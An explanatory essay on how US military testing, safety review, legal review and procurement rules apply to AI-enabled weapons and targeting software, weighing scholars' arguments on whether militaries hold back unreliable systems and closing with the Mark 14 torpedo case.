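# Military testing and procurement as a check on the deployment of AI

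## How militaries test and approve a new weapon

Military test and evaluation is how an armed force checks whether a new weapon works, and whether it is safe enough to give to troops, before buying it in quantity. Most large militaries follow a roughly similar sequence. Officers state what they need, engineers test the design, ordinary soldiers try the product in the field, and lawyers and safety officials give their approval before a senior official orders full production. These procedures were developed for missiles, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Armed forces now also buy AI, both in autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input) and in decision-support systems (software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a human to approve). Would the same procedures stop faulty AI from reaching troops?

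This section follows the American system step by step because it is the best documented. Suppose the US Army wants a missile that destroys tanks beyond the soldier's line of sight. The soldier fires it towards an area, and image-recognition software trained on pictures of vehicles uses a camera in the nose to find a tank and steer the missile into it. Test ranges have dealt with similar motors and warheads for decades, but the software is new. Because the software selects the target, the missile is an autonomous weapon system. It would therefore fall under Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons issued by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The directive would add a senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon, to the ordinary approval stages.

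### Requirement, design tests and hazards

The Army first writes down its requirements for the missile, such as its range, its weight and how often it must hit. Army leaders then approve or reject them. Engineers will later test the missile against these requirements, so vague ones cause lasting problems. The Defense Science Board, which independently advises the secretary of defense, argued in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) that the requirements for an AI system must also state which decisions the machine may make. For the missile, that would include what it does when it finds no tank.

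The programme must then pass three formal decisions. After milestone A, engineers develop the technology further. Full engineering development starts after milestone B, and production starts after milestone C. At each milestone, a senior acquisition official can refuse to let the programme continue. For most large programmes, this official is the civilian who heads buying for the service.

Most developmental testing happens between milestones B and C. The contractor and government engineers run these tests during design to find out whether the missile meets its specification, for example whether the motor burns for long enough or the camera picks out a tank at the stated distance. The programme manager, the official in charge of delivering the missile, receives the results and decides what to fix. A missile can pass all these tests and still be useless, because the specification may be wrong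 or out of date. The Defense Science Board noted that years can pass between the requirement and the final field tests, while the enemy changes. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the average expected time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programmes.

Engineers carry out a hazard analysis alongside the tests, following the military standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. They list what could go wrong and grade each hazard for severity and probability. A matrix combines the two grades into a level of risk.

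| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

One hazard is that the rocket motor ignites while soldiers are loading the missile. Someone could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers judge the event unlikely but possible during the missile's life, its probability is "remote", and the risk is rated Serious on the matrix. A second safety switch on the igniter might lower the probability to "improbable" and the risk to Medium. An official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. NDIA, an American defence industry association, dates this rule to a 2007 policy change. The programme manager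 can accept the lower levels of risk, but only more senior people in the acquisition chain can accept serious and high risks.

The standard forbids no level of risk outright. It defines acceptable risk as the risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This step therefore guarantees that a named person has looked at the hazard and signed. The people who sign are generally also responsible for the missile's cost and schedule.

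A software hazard might be a missile steering into a bus that it has classified as a tank. The severity is again catastrophic, but nobody has a good way to estimate the probability. The standard therefore treats software differently. As NDIA explains, engineers grade how much control the software has over the hazard, with "autonomous" as the highest grade, and combine that grade with the severity to determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If they skip this work, the hazard receives a preset risk level; otherwise, they use what they learned to reassess the risk.

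In effect, the standard replaces an unknown probability with a required amount of careful engineering. This is sensible for conventional software, because a reviewer can read the code that determines when the warhead arms. The image recogniser's code mostly multiplies numbers whose values came from training. Those values determine whether it labels a shape a tank or a bus, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading them.

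### Operational testing and the production decision

In operational testing, ordinary troops rather than engineers fire the missile in realistic conditions to find out whether it works as intended. Each service has its own agency that runs these tests. For large programmes, a separate Pentagon body, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), supervises them. Congress created the office in 1983. Its oversight list contains the programmes whose testing it supervises.

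The main reason to separate the tester from the buyer is incentives. The programme manager has promised a working missile by a certain date, and a bad result brings delay and awkward questions. GAO found that programmes regularly start from unrealistic business cases, with optimistic assumptions about how the tests will go. A manager who also designed the final test could make it easy without falsifying anything, by choosing a clear day, a short range and a lone tank in an open field.

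Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, accordingly makes the director and staff of the office independent of every official responsible for buying. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and can remove the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director may give views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone else's approval, send observers to operational tests and see the records. The director may advise on developmental testing but has no other role in it. In December 2025 Congress added a duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, which is slightly at odds with the office's independence.

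The office's power comes from section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, under which a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed its initial operational testing. That testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many missiles the Army must buy for the test. The contractor's employees may not help to conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do when the weapon is in combat, and the contractor may not help to set the criteria for judging the results. An assessment based on simulation alone does not count as operational testing. Afterwards the director sends the same report to the secretary and the defence committees of Congress, stating whether the testing was adequate and whether the missile is effective and suitable for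 combat. The final decision on full-rate production must wait for this report. Under section 4172, a missile also needs realistic lethality testing, with shots at suitable targets, before it can go beyond low-rate initial production.

The director can delay testing, and therefore full production, by refusing to approve the test plan, but cannot cancel the missile. Section 4171 does not require the report to be favourable, so once the committees have it, the Pentagon may order ten thousand missiles that the director has found unsuitable. The section also does not prevent the Pentagon from using an untested weapon in combat. If the Pentagon decides to use the missile before the production decision, the director must submit a report as soon as practicable afterwards.

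The report can embarrass people and inform those who control the money, but its audience has shrunk. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had taken all its public reports off its website. Congress still gets its copies.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered cuts to the office in May 2025, concluded that it slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The criticism has some merit. The Defense Science Board found that contractor, developmental and operational tests tend to run one after another, with clumsy hand-offs, when a single well-planned event could often serve all three. But GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine", blamed for delays that stem from promises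 programmes made years earlier. Less testing would hide those problems until the weapon was in use.

### Lawyers, networks and fielding

Before a state uses a new weapon, it conducts a legal review to check that the use would not break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires every party to do this. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a review, which military lawyers carry out. They ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. A negative opinion should stop the purchase.

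Lawyers can answer most of this for a new rifle cartridge from a description and some ballistics data. Whether the imagined missile can be aimed at a military target depends on its error rates, so the lawyer has to rely on whatever the testers measured. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate and does not require states to publish the result of the review. Lawyers also disagree on whether decision-support software that only recommends a target is a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", and therefore on whether Article 36 covers it at all.

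Any software that will run on a government network also needs a security approval called an authority to operate. A designated official weighs the risk of intrusion and data loss, and can keep the software off the network by refusing approval. The approval does not show that the software does its job well, so a program that ranks targets badly can still have one. This matters more for decision-support systems than for missiles, because a software tool outside any weapon programme may face few other formal checks.

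The acquisition executive uses the test report to decide whether to approve full-rate production. The Army then issues the missile to its units after its own officials certify, in a release procedure, that the missile is safe and that the units can maintain it.

### What Congress requires and what officials can waive

Some of these gates rest on statute and others on the department's own policy, and those based on policy restrain a secretary less. Only Congress can lift a statutory duty such as the operational test before full-rate production. The hazard matrix, the American legal weapons review and Directive 3000.09 are policy, which officials can rewrite or waive in a particular case. In November 2025, as GAO recounts, the secretary issued a memorandum, without a vote in Congress, directing the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. Statute does make some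 waivers visible, because section 139 requires the director to assess in each annual report the waivers of testing requirements granted that year.

Statutory protection applies automatically only to expensive programmes, though. The Defense Science Board puts the threshold for a major programme at more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. An Army missile bought by the tens of thousands would cross it, but an image recogniser bought on its own might cost a small fraction of that, and the harm it can do has little to do with its price. The director can designate a smaller programme as major, which makes the approved test plan and the report mandatory, but doesn't have to.

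Congress also created an alternative testing pathway in Section 218 of the defence authorisation act of December 2025. Programmes on it are exempt from separate initial operational testing and from the usual master plan for tests. The service must instead follow a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing, and collect raw data throughout. For programmes under the office's oversight, the director may see all the data and must judge whether they are sufficient, but may not require a particular test or advance approval.

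The pathway covers any programme that the secretary designates, and new programmes for software and its associated hardware. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the section makes certain software programmes eligible for the pathway but does not guarantee them access. The act's definition appears broader, because it covers software programmes begun on or after 18 December 2025 without designation. If that reading is right, the best-known statutory gate no longer applies automatically to new military software, which will include most military AI.

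### The faster routes

Even before that, a programme did not have to go through every milestone. The Pentagon has several acquisition pathways, and officials pick the one that suits the purchase.

Urgent-need purchases must finish within two years, so officials shorten the tests. The Defense Science Board warned that such programmes may never have a complete set of requirements, which leaves testers without a full list of things to check. Middle-tier programmes build a prototype or field a nearly finished product in under five years, and a prototype can go straight into operational use. The Board saw that compressed schedules left problems to surface in late tests in these programmes too. The operational test office oversees few of them. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly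 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), the source of that count, raised the question of whether Congress needs to require such oversight explicitly.

The software pathway departs furthest from the old sequence. Its programmes do not count as major programmes however much they cost, and they must show something useful within a year of receiving funds. The Defense Science Board looked at Kessel Run, an Air Force project that writes software for the centres that plan air operations. Kessel Run released new software for one or another of its applications every 3.3 hours on average, and a change took about eight hours to go from the decision to write it to live use. It could do this because it held a continuous authority to operate, which approves the whole software environment instead of each application. It also routinely put software into use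 before developmental and operational testing were formally complete, and let users report the bugs. None of this software was safety-critical. Releasing software this way seems acceptable for a scheduling tool, but would be harder to justify for a tool that ranks targets.

Weapons can be developed quickly and still be tested well. GAO compared Pentagon policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early and test in repeated small rounds with real users. It found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent needs, but they were largely missing from the policies for major and middle-tier programmes, where most of the money goes.

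The Army could split its missile between two acquisition routes, developing the airframe as a middle-tier prototype and the image recogniser on the software pathway. The two parts would then have to pass different reviews, and someone would have to make sure they were also tested together.

### Why machine learning fits the sequence badly

All weapon testing relies on samples. The Army can fire perhaps a few dozen test shots of a missile, and it infers the rest of the missile's performance from those. The inference is sound for the missile's flight, because physics gives good reason to expect that a missile that flies well on very cold and very hot days will also fly well on a mild one. The Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that testers can draw conclusions about untested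 conditions only if they can describe how performance varies between the tested ones. Machine learning lacks the underlying theory for that, and small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output. A recogniser that finds tanks in snow and in mud may fail in slush. Nobody can list all the scenes the camera will record, and rare errors take a great many trials to find. The office offers testers a guidebook and emerging guidance, but no formally approved policy.

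A trained network's behaviour also comes from data. Engineers normally break a requirement into smaller ones and assign each to a component that they can test alone, but no component of a trained network corresponds to "do not attack buses". If the training pictures contained few buses, the fault is in the training set, and a test team that examines only the finished missile may never see it. An enemy can also tamper with the data. The Defense Science Board lists ways to do this, including altering the training data, its labels, or the test data. Altered test data could make a bad system score well.

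Then there are updates. An approval applies to the configuration that the testers had in front of them. Retraining the recogniser on new pictures changes its behaviour everywhere, including on scenes it used to get right, and fitting a better camera can do the same without anyone touching the software. How much this matters depends on the pace of change, and here the Defense Science Board was more reassuring than one might expect. For software that recognises major combat vehicles, it considered today's testing generally adequate, because such vehicles change slowly, training data exist and testers can measure the error rates. The imagined missile is thus close to the easy end. (The judgment does assume that tanks go on looking like tanks, and crews who weld cages to their turrets may upset it.)

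The Board's harder cases were systems for countering roadside bombs, where the enemy adapts within days or hours, and electronic warfare equipment that learns during the engagement, faster than a person could follow. For such equipment, it recommended testing fixed limits on inputs and outputs beforehand, along with an alarm for situations unlike the training data. It concluded that testing tied to programme milestones will not keep up.

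The missile has one task, but a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has many. An officer can use the same model to summarise a report and to compare possible targets. Operational testing needs a stated use, with typical users and realistic conditions. Testers may find that the model summarises reports well, but that result is weak evidence of how well it compares targets. The officer can move from one use to the other by wording a request differently, without the model having to pass another milestone.

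The gates treat a person's approval of the software's output as a safeguard, but its value depends on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. In the hazard analysis, software that only informs an operator's decision gets a lower grade of control than software that acts alone, so it needs less rigorous work. If a tired operator approves nearly everything on the screen, the two kinds of software behave much alike, and the lower grade was a mistake. Scoring the software against a set of labelled pictures will not reveal this. Operational testing, with ordinary troops at the controls, is the only gate designed to measure the person and the machine together. Passing it can also add to the problem. The Defense Science Board describes one role of testing as building the trust that makes troops willing to rely on a system without controlling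 it, and they will still have that trust in conditions that no one tested.

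## Arguments about whether militaries hold back unreliable weapons

Several American checks on new weapons rest on policies that officials can rewrite or waive. That would matter less if armed forces had their own reasons to keep faulty weapons from their troops. Scholars of military technology disagree about how strong those reasons are and whether they still hold when a military is competing with a rival.

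### The case that armed forces want weapons that work

The optimistic argument is that militaries hold back unreliable weapons because they suffer when those weapons fail. A missile that veers back towards its launcher can kill the soldiers who fired it, and one that misses leaves the enemy tank free to shoot. An army that buys many such missiles loses battles. Commanders know this, so they refuse equipment they distrust, which gives buyers a reason to find the faults first. On this view, armies test out of self-interest and would keep testing even if the rules became looser.

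The main proponent of the view that militaries hold back unreliable weapons is Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the last revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and that a system with large safety flaws does not, by definition, work well. He adds that modern armed forces test strictly, and that the difficulty of validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. One objection is that armed forces use computer networks despite their well-known security holes. Horowitz replies that such a network works well until someone hacks it, whereas an algorithm trained on poor data can fail without enemy interference.

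In June 2026, Horowitz applied the same reasoning to a new revision of the directive that President Trump had ordered. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he was less concerned about the changes because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He still wanted Congress to write into law that humans make the decision to use force, so he evidently doesn't think the military's self-interest is a sufficient safeguard.

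Horowitz's article is about nuclear forces, where the argument is strongest. A false warning of a missile attack could lead to the destruction of the country that built the warning system. Horowitz writes that trust matters much more there than testing and validation do for regular weapons. A faulty drone does its owner far less harm, so the owner has less incentive to find the fault.

There is some evidence that soldiers refuse to use weapons they distrust. Horowitz cites survey research from almost a decade ago in which troops who call for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the newer designs were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. But both groups were rejecting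 equipment that worked, which suggests that their trust depended on familiarity rather than reliability.

Whether a system is too unreliable to use also depends on how well the job is done without it. On the podcast episode *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Horowitz said that people too rarely ask what did the job before the AI, and how well. If tired analysts misidentify more targets than the software does, holding the software back leads to more deaths. Making that comparison requires measuring the error rates of both.

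### When confidence and reliability part company

Commanders act on how well they think a weapon works. Horowitz describes how that belief can differ from actual performance over a technology's life. Early on, enthusiastic users overestimate the technology and fall into automation bias. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and its users treat it as right 95% of the time, they will miss errors they could have caught. He counts the friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot missiles in 2003 as an example. Later, disappointment and accidents lower confidence while engineers keep improving the product. The result is a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than its reputation and armed forces use it too little. With experience, users eventually judge the technology accurately, which he calls calibration.

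He argues that the risk is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough to prompt deployment but researchers have not yet solved large safety problems. Faster progress might shorten that period. Very slow progress would also reduce accidents, because armed forces would conclude that the systems were not ready.

Horowitz calls the cycle notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype phase. Still, the cycle supports much of the pessimists' case. In the early period, an army may sincerely want a weapon that works and believe that it has one. A test would correct the belief, but a confident army sees little to gain from testing. Horowitz puts his hope in training and familiarity, although his own experiments on operators' trust found the most overconfidence among people who knew a little about AI. Software also changes much faster than rifles did. If a supplier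 replaces its model every few months, users may have to learn new weaknesses each time and never reach calibration.

He is the leading optimist, but he also expects insecure governments to accept machines that secure ones would turn down. A nuclear power that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike has more reason to gamble on automation, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may favor machines for that reason alone.

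### Fear of falling behind

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) that there was no AI arms race at the time. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, whereas in a classic arms race total military spending grows by more than 10% a year. But he worries that officials who believe in a race will act as if they were in one and, out of insecurity, cut tests to field AI before the rival does.

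He agrees with the optimists that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust equipment, and they often give up compactness or ease of use to get it. But he doubts that they are as averse to accidents as outsiders assume. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds made up nearly 32% of deaths in service. Military institutions regard deaths in training and trials as tragic but unavoidable, so they may tolerate an unreliable weapon if they badly want what it offers.

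Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Because the military was risking its own people, self-interest should have kept it from cutting the tests, but it did not. The Osprey is weaker evidence that competition with rivals leads militaries to cut testing, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor.

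Scharre concludes that slow procurement does not prevent poor testing, since a programme can lose years in one stage and take shortcuts in another. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

By October 2025, in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre was talking mostly about speed in combat. He repeated a question from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions faster than people could make good ones. That pressure is another way that armed forces could come to field unreliable weapons, because they could test an autonomous weapon thoroughly, learn its error rate and field it anyway. But Scharre added that American officers strongly want humans to stay involved, and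 that armed forces tend to be conservative because nobody knows what works until there is a war.

### What counts as a test

An army might also buy bad AI because it accepts the wrong evidence. Khlaaf and West (2025) raise this concern in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They explain that in established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use, and engineers must then show that the system stays within that limit. One common scale, the safety integrity level, grades how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level it may fail up to one time in ten, and at the highest no more than once in 10,000.

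Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have instead used their own methods, chiefly general benchmarks and red-teaming (probing a model for harmful outputs), and have invoked a race with China to justify lower standards. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles. A language model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence of how well it will identify targets. Their American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group assigned to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models. By their account, it looked at broad capabilities instead of starting from defence safety practice, and it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

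Khlaaf and West agree with Horowitz that militaries have an interest in reliable systems. They think that poorly tested models would weaken the United States against China, partly because commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. But they doubt that officials will act on that interest while suppliers define the tests. Their paper probably overstates how firm the old limits on risk were, at least for American weapons, since the US military's system-safety standard doesn't forbid any level of risk outright. Most of the paper's evidence comes from what companies and officials have proposed. Contracts and test records would show whether armed forces now follow those proposals when they buy.

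### Lindsay's institutional argument

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, gives a reason for doubt that would apply even if a military had no rival and its suppliers were perfectly honest. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), he treats machine learning as automated prediction, which fills in missing information using patterns in old data. Prediction is useful only to people who have good data and have decided how to use the answer. Companies get both from stable institutions, such as shared technical standards and enforceable rules. In war, the enemy hides and bluffs, every campaign has unique features, and politicians and commanders argue about the aims. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that resemble a civilian office, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence analysis, and to disappoint in combat.

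Lindsay discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist whose argument implies that some faults will escape even a conscientious tester. Parnas resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. The shield's software had to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could invalidate some of them on the day of battle. Parnas argued that nobody could test the system in realistic conditions before its first use. Military software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave them no time. A war that lasts for years does leave time, so his conclusion only partly applies to drones or targeting software, though early users would still be the ones testing them.

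Lindsay also questions whether "the military" has a single interest in reliability. Soldiers who need a weapon to work may want something different from the office that buys it. The services and their contractors gain money and influence from overselling AI, while the losses when it disappoints are spread across many people and outsiders struggle to judge the claims. Parnas reported that people had told him they knew the missile-shield software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research.

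Part of the argument is out of date. Lindsay listed tasks with long chains of reasoning among those poorly suited to machine learning, but leading models now handle many of them well. Better reasoning helps less when the enemy does something that was not in the training data and that testers did not anticipate.

### Two models of a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mathematically models a worry like Scharre's. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and knows its own level and its rival's. In every round, each state decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A version one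 step below that limit is weaker but safer. After each round, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and at level 3 it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Waiting is therefore like testing, because it can make deployment safer but risks letting the rival deploy first.

A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Without one, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* lies between 0 and 1 and measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. Losing is therefore always better than a disaster, but the states may still risk one.

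More enmity never makes the race safer. The effect of how far behind a state is depends on how hostile the rivals are. A state that is far behind tends to wait, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners on safety. A bitter rival that is behind but still capable will gamble on a crude version, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If that laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can now get the same performance more safely. With milder enmity, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

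Safety research can backfire too. In one of the draft's cases, enmity is fairly low (*e* = 0.3) and one state starts ahead. Both states deploy the most powerful version at once if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. If the risk is above about 20%, in the safest outcome the model allows, they wait, and use a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. Suppose engineers cut the risk from 21% to 16%. With the draft's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. A partial fix to a military AI system could do similar harm if it persuaded officials that the system was good enough to deploy.

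Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that deployed, which should give each state the strongest self-interested reason for caution. The states can still take risks that leave both worse off than if they could have committed to caution, because each fears what the other will gain by winning. This is a problem for the optimists, whose argument relies on the harm a faulty weapon does to its owner.

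What if states cannot see how far their rivals have got? Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, address this with a separate model, published in a peer-reviewed journal. Each state *i* has a research capability *x*ᵢ and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety takes away from performance, so performance is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. State 1 wins with probability

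exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The winner then deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55% when *m* is 1 and to about 88% when *m* is 10. Races with a higher *m* are usually more dangerous because states gain more by cutting safety.

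When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is large but cut safety drastically if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger in most races, so public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. The reverse holds in highly decisive races. Openness about military AI would therefore help in most cases but could be harmful where a small lead seems likely to decide the outcome.

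The two models treat close races differently, partly because states in the draft can wait and learn, while those in the published model make a single choice about safety. Both assume that a state acts as one person and knows the relevant odds, leaving out the suppliers, programme managers and test offices involved in real procurement. Both also assume that the winner gains a large strategic advantage, which a slightly better image recogniser would not provide. The models show that rivalry can overcome a state's interest in safety, but they do not estimate how often it does.

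### Who pays for a failure

An army can skip a worthwhile test even if it has no rival and judges the risk accurately. In an invented example, a test would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2% but delay the weapon.

| | Military | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of a serious failure | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Expected cost without the test (10%) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Expected cost with the test (2%) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
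| Saving from the test | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Cost of the delay | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The test would prevent 4 units of harm to the military but cost it 6, so the military skips it, even though the test would prevent 12 units of harm in total. Suppose the harms were swapped, so that a failure did 100 units of harm to the military and 50 to outsiders. The total harm would be the same, but the test would now prevent 8 units of harm to the military, which is more than its cost, so the military would run it.

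The other arguments fit into the same calculation. Fear of a rival increases the harm an army expects from delay. Overconfidence reduces the benefit it expects from testing, because an army that puts the initial risk at 5% expects the test to save it only 1.5.

A military's self-interest protects its own troops and missions better than it protects civilians. Engineers can make an anti-tank missile's image recogniser less strict so that it misses fewer tanks, but the missile will then hit more buses. Missed tanks endanger the soldiers who fired the missile, while the people on the buses have no say in its requirements. Lindsay observes that most commanders accept a degree of error, including civilian casualties, as part of fighting. Similarly, a war that spreads by accident harms whole populations, but very little of that harm falls on the office that approved the weapon. More of it falls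 on national leaders, which supports Horowitz's argument that they will want to keep control of escalation.

One reply is that killing civilians also hurts the military that does it, because it can turn local people and allies against the campaign and lead legislators to impose new restrictions. In the example, the military would run the test if it counted more than a quarter of the outsiders' loss as its own, because its loss from a failure would then exceed 75. NOTUS reported that the American military's use of AI came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data, and that senators of both parties were pushing for more limits. But the scrutiny came after the strike. These consequences also depend on the public learning what happened, and they may fall on people who had no part in the decision to skip a test. They do narrow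 the gap, probably more so in countries with a free press and an active legislature.

### What the later evidence should show

If Horowitz is right, armed forces should delay or drop AI that performs poorly in tests, even when no law requires it, and troops should stop using tools that prove unreliable. Failures from overconfidence should become rarer as militaries gain experience with a technology. Repeated cases in which officials saw poor results and fielded the weapon anyway would be strong evidence against his view.

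If Scharre is right, militaries will test weapons less when officials fear a rival, and least of all in wartime. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force, but urgent language like this is weak evidence for his argument. Stronger evidence would be that particular tests were then shortened or dropped. In a draft model, Stafford and colleagues predict that the state taking the most risk will be a hostile one that is behind but still has a real chance of winning.

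Khlaaf and West would expect contracts to accept a supplier's general test scores instead of requiring tests for the intended use. Lindsay would expect systems to pass their tests but then need constant repair in combat, while AI for office work does comparatively well. If it matters as much as the example suggests who is harmed by failures, we should expect the same programme to test more thoroughly for danger to its own troops than for danger to civilians.

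Several of these accounts could explain why a military used a faulty targeting tool in wartime. The most useful evidence for telling them apart is what officials knew when they approved it. If they had seen poor test results, they thought a delay would be worse than using the tool, or that the victims were too distant to matter. If they had good results from the wrong test, the standard of evidence was the problem. If they had no results, the next thing to look for is the reason they gave for not testing.

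## What past weapons programmes show

For some older weapons, investigators have published what officials knew when they approved the weapon and what they refused to believe afterwards, so these programmes are useful for checking the theories about self-interest. The cases below are all American and all famous. They can show how testing fails or stops a bad weapon, but not how often each happens, because historians are more likely to write about a torpedo that didn't explode than about a faulty fuze that an inspector sent back to the factory.

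### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14, a torpedo that ran too deep, sometimes exploded before it reached the ship, and sometimes hit the ship without exploding. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had designed the torpedo, tested it at its own station in Newport, Rhode Island, and then judged the complaints about it. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy took 21 months of war to fix all three faults.

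The Bureau had tested the torpedo extensively. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history of the war, explains why the tests missed the depth error. The torpedo held its depth by sensing water pressure, and the Bureau had moved the sensor to a place where it gave false readings. The recorder that engineers used to check the depth was also badly placed and had the same error, so the two readings agreed. Engineers sometimes also fired torpedoes through nets, which showed a different depth, but they trusted the recorder because nets don't hang straight in a current.

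Saving money made the tests less realistic. To recover torpedoes after test shots, engineers replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled head that made the torpedo float at the end of its run. The two heads had once weighed about the same, but the Bureau kept adding explosive to the warhead, from 507 pounds to 668, which made it heavier than the test head. In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody checked how far under. In 1938, destroyers practising off California saw many of their torpedoes surface with mud on their noses in 90 feet of water, a good warning that they were running too deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

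The early explosions came from a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to sense a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where ships have no armour. In May 1926 a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine hulk on the first shot. The Bureau never ran another destructive test before the war. (Matthews counts two live shots, one of which failed.) Most of the other tests took place in a single magnetic latitude, although the earth's field varies around the world. The Bureau also hid the exploder from the fleet until 1941 and issued a dummy version in its place, so the people who would depend on it could not find its faults. In 1939 a physicist whom the Bureau had sent to Newport reported that engineers there were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were not enough.

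Matthews adds that the Navy may not have needed the exploder. The Bureau had wanted it to sink armoured battleships. By the 1930s the submarines' main job was sinking merchant ships, which an ordinary contact exploder could do, but nobody changed the requirement.

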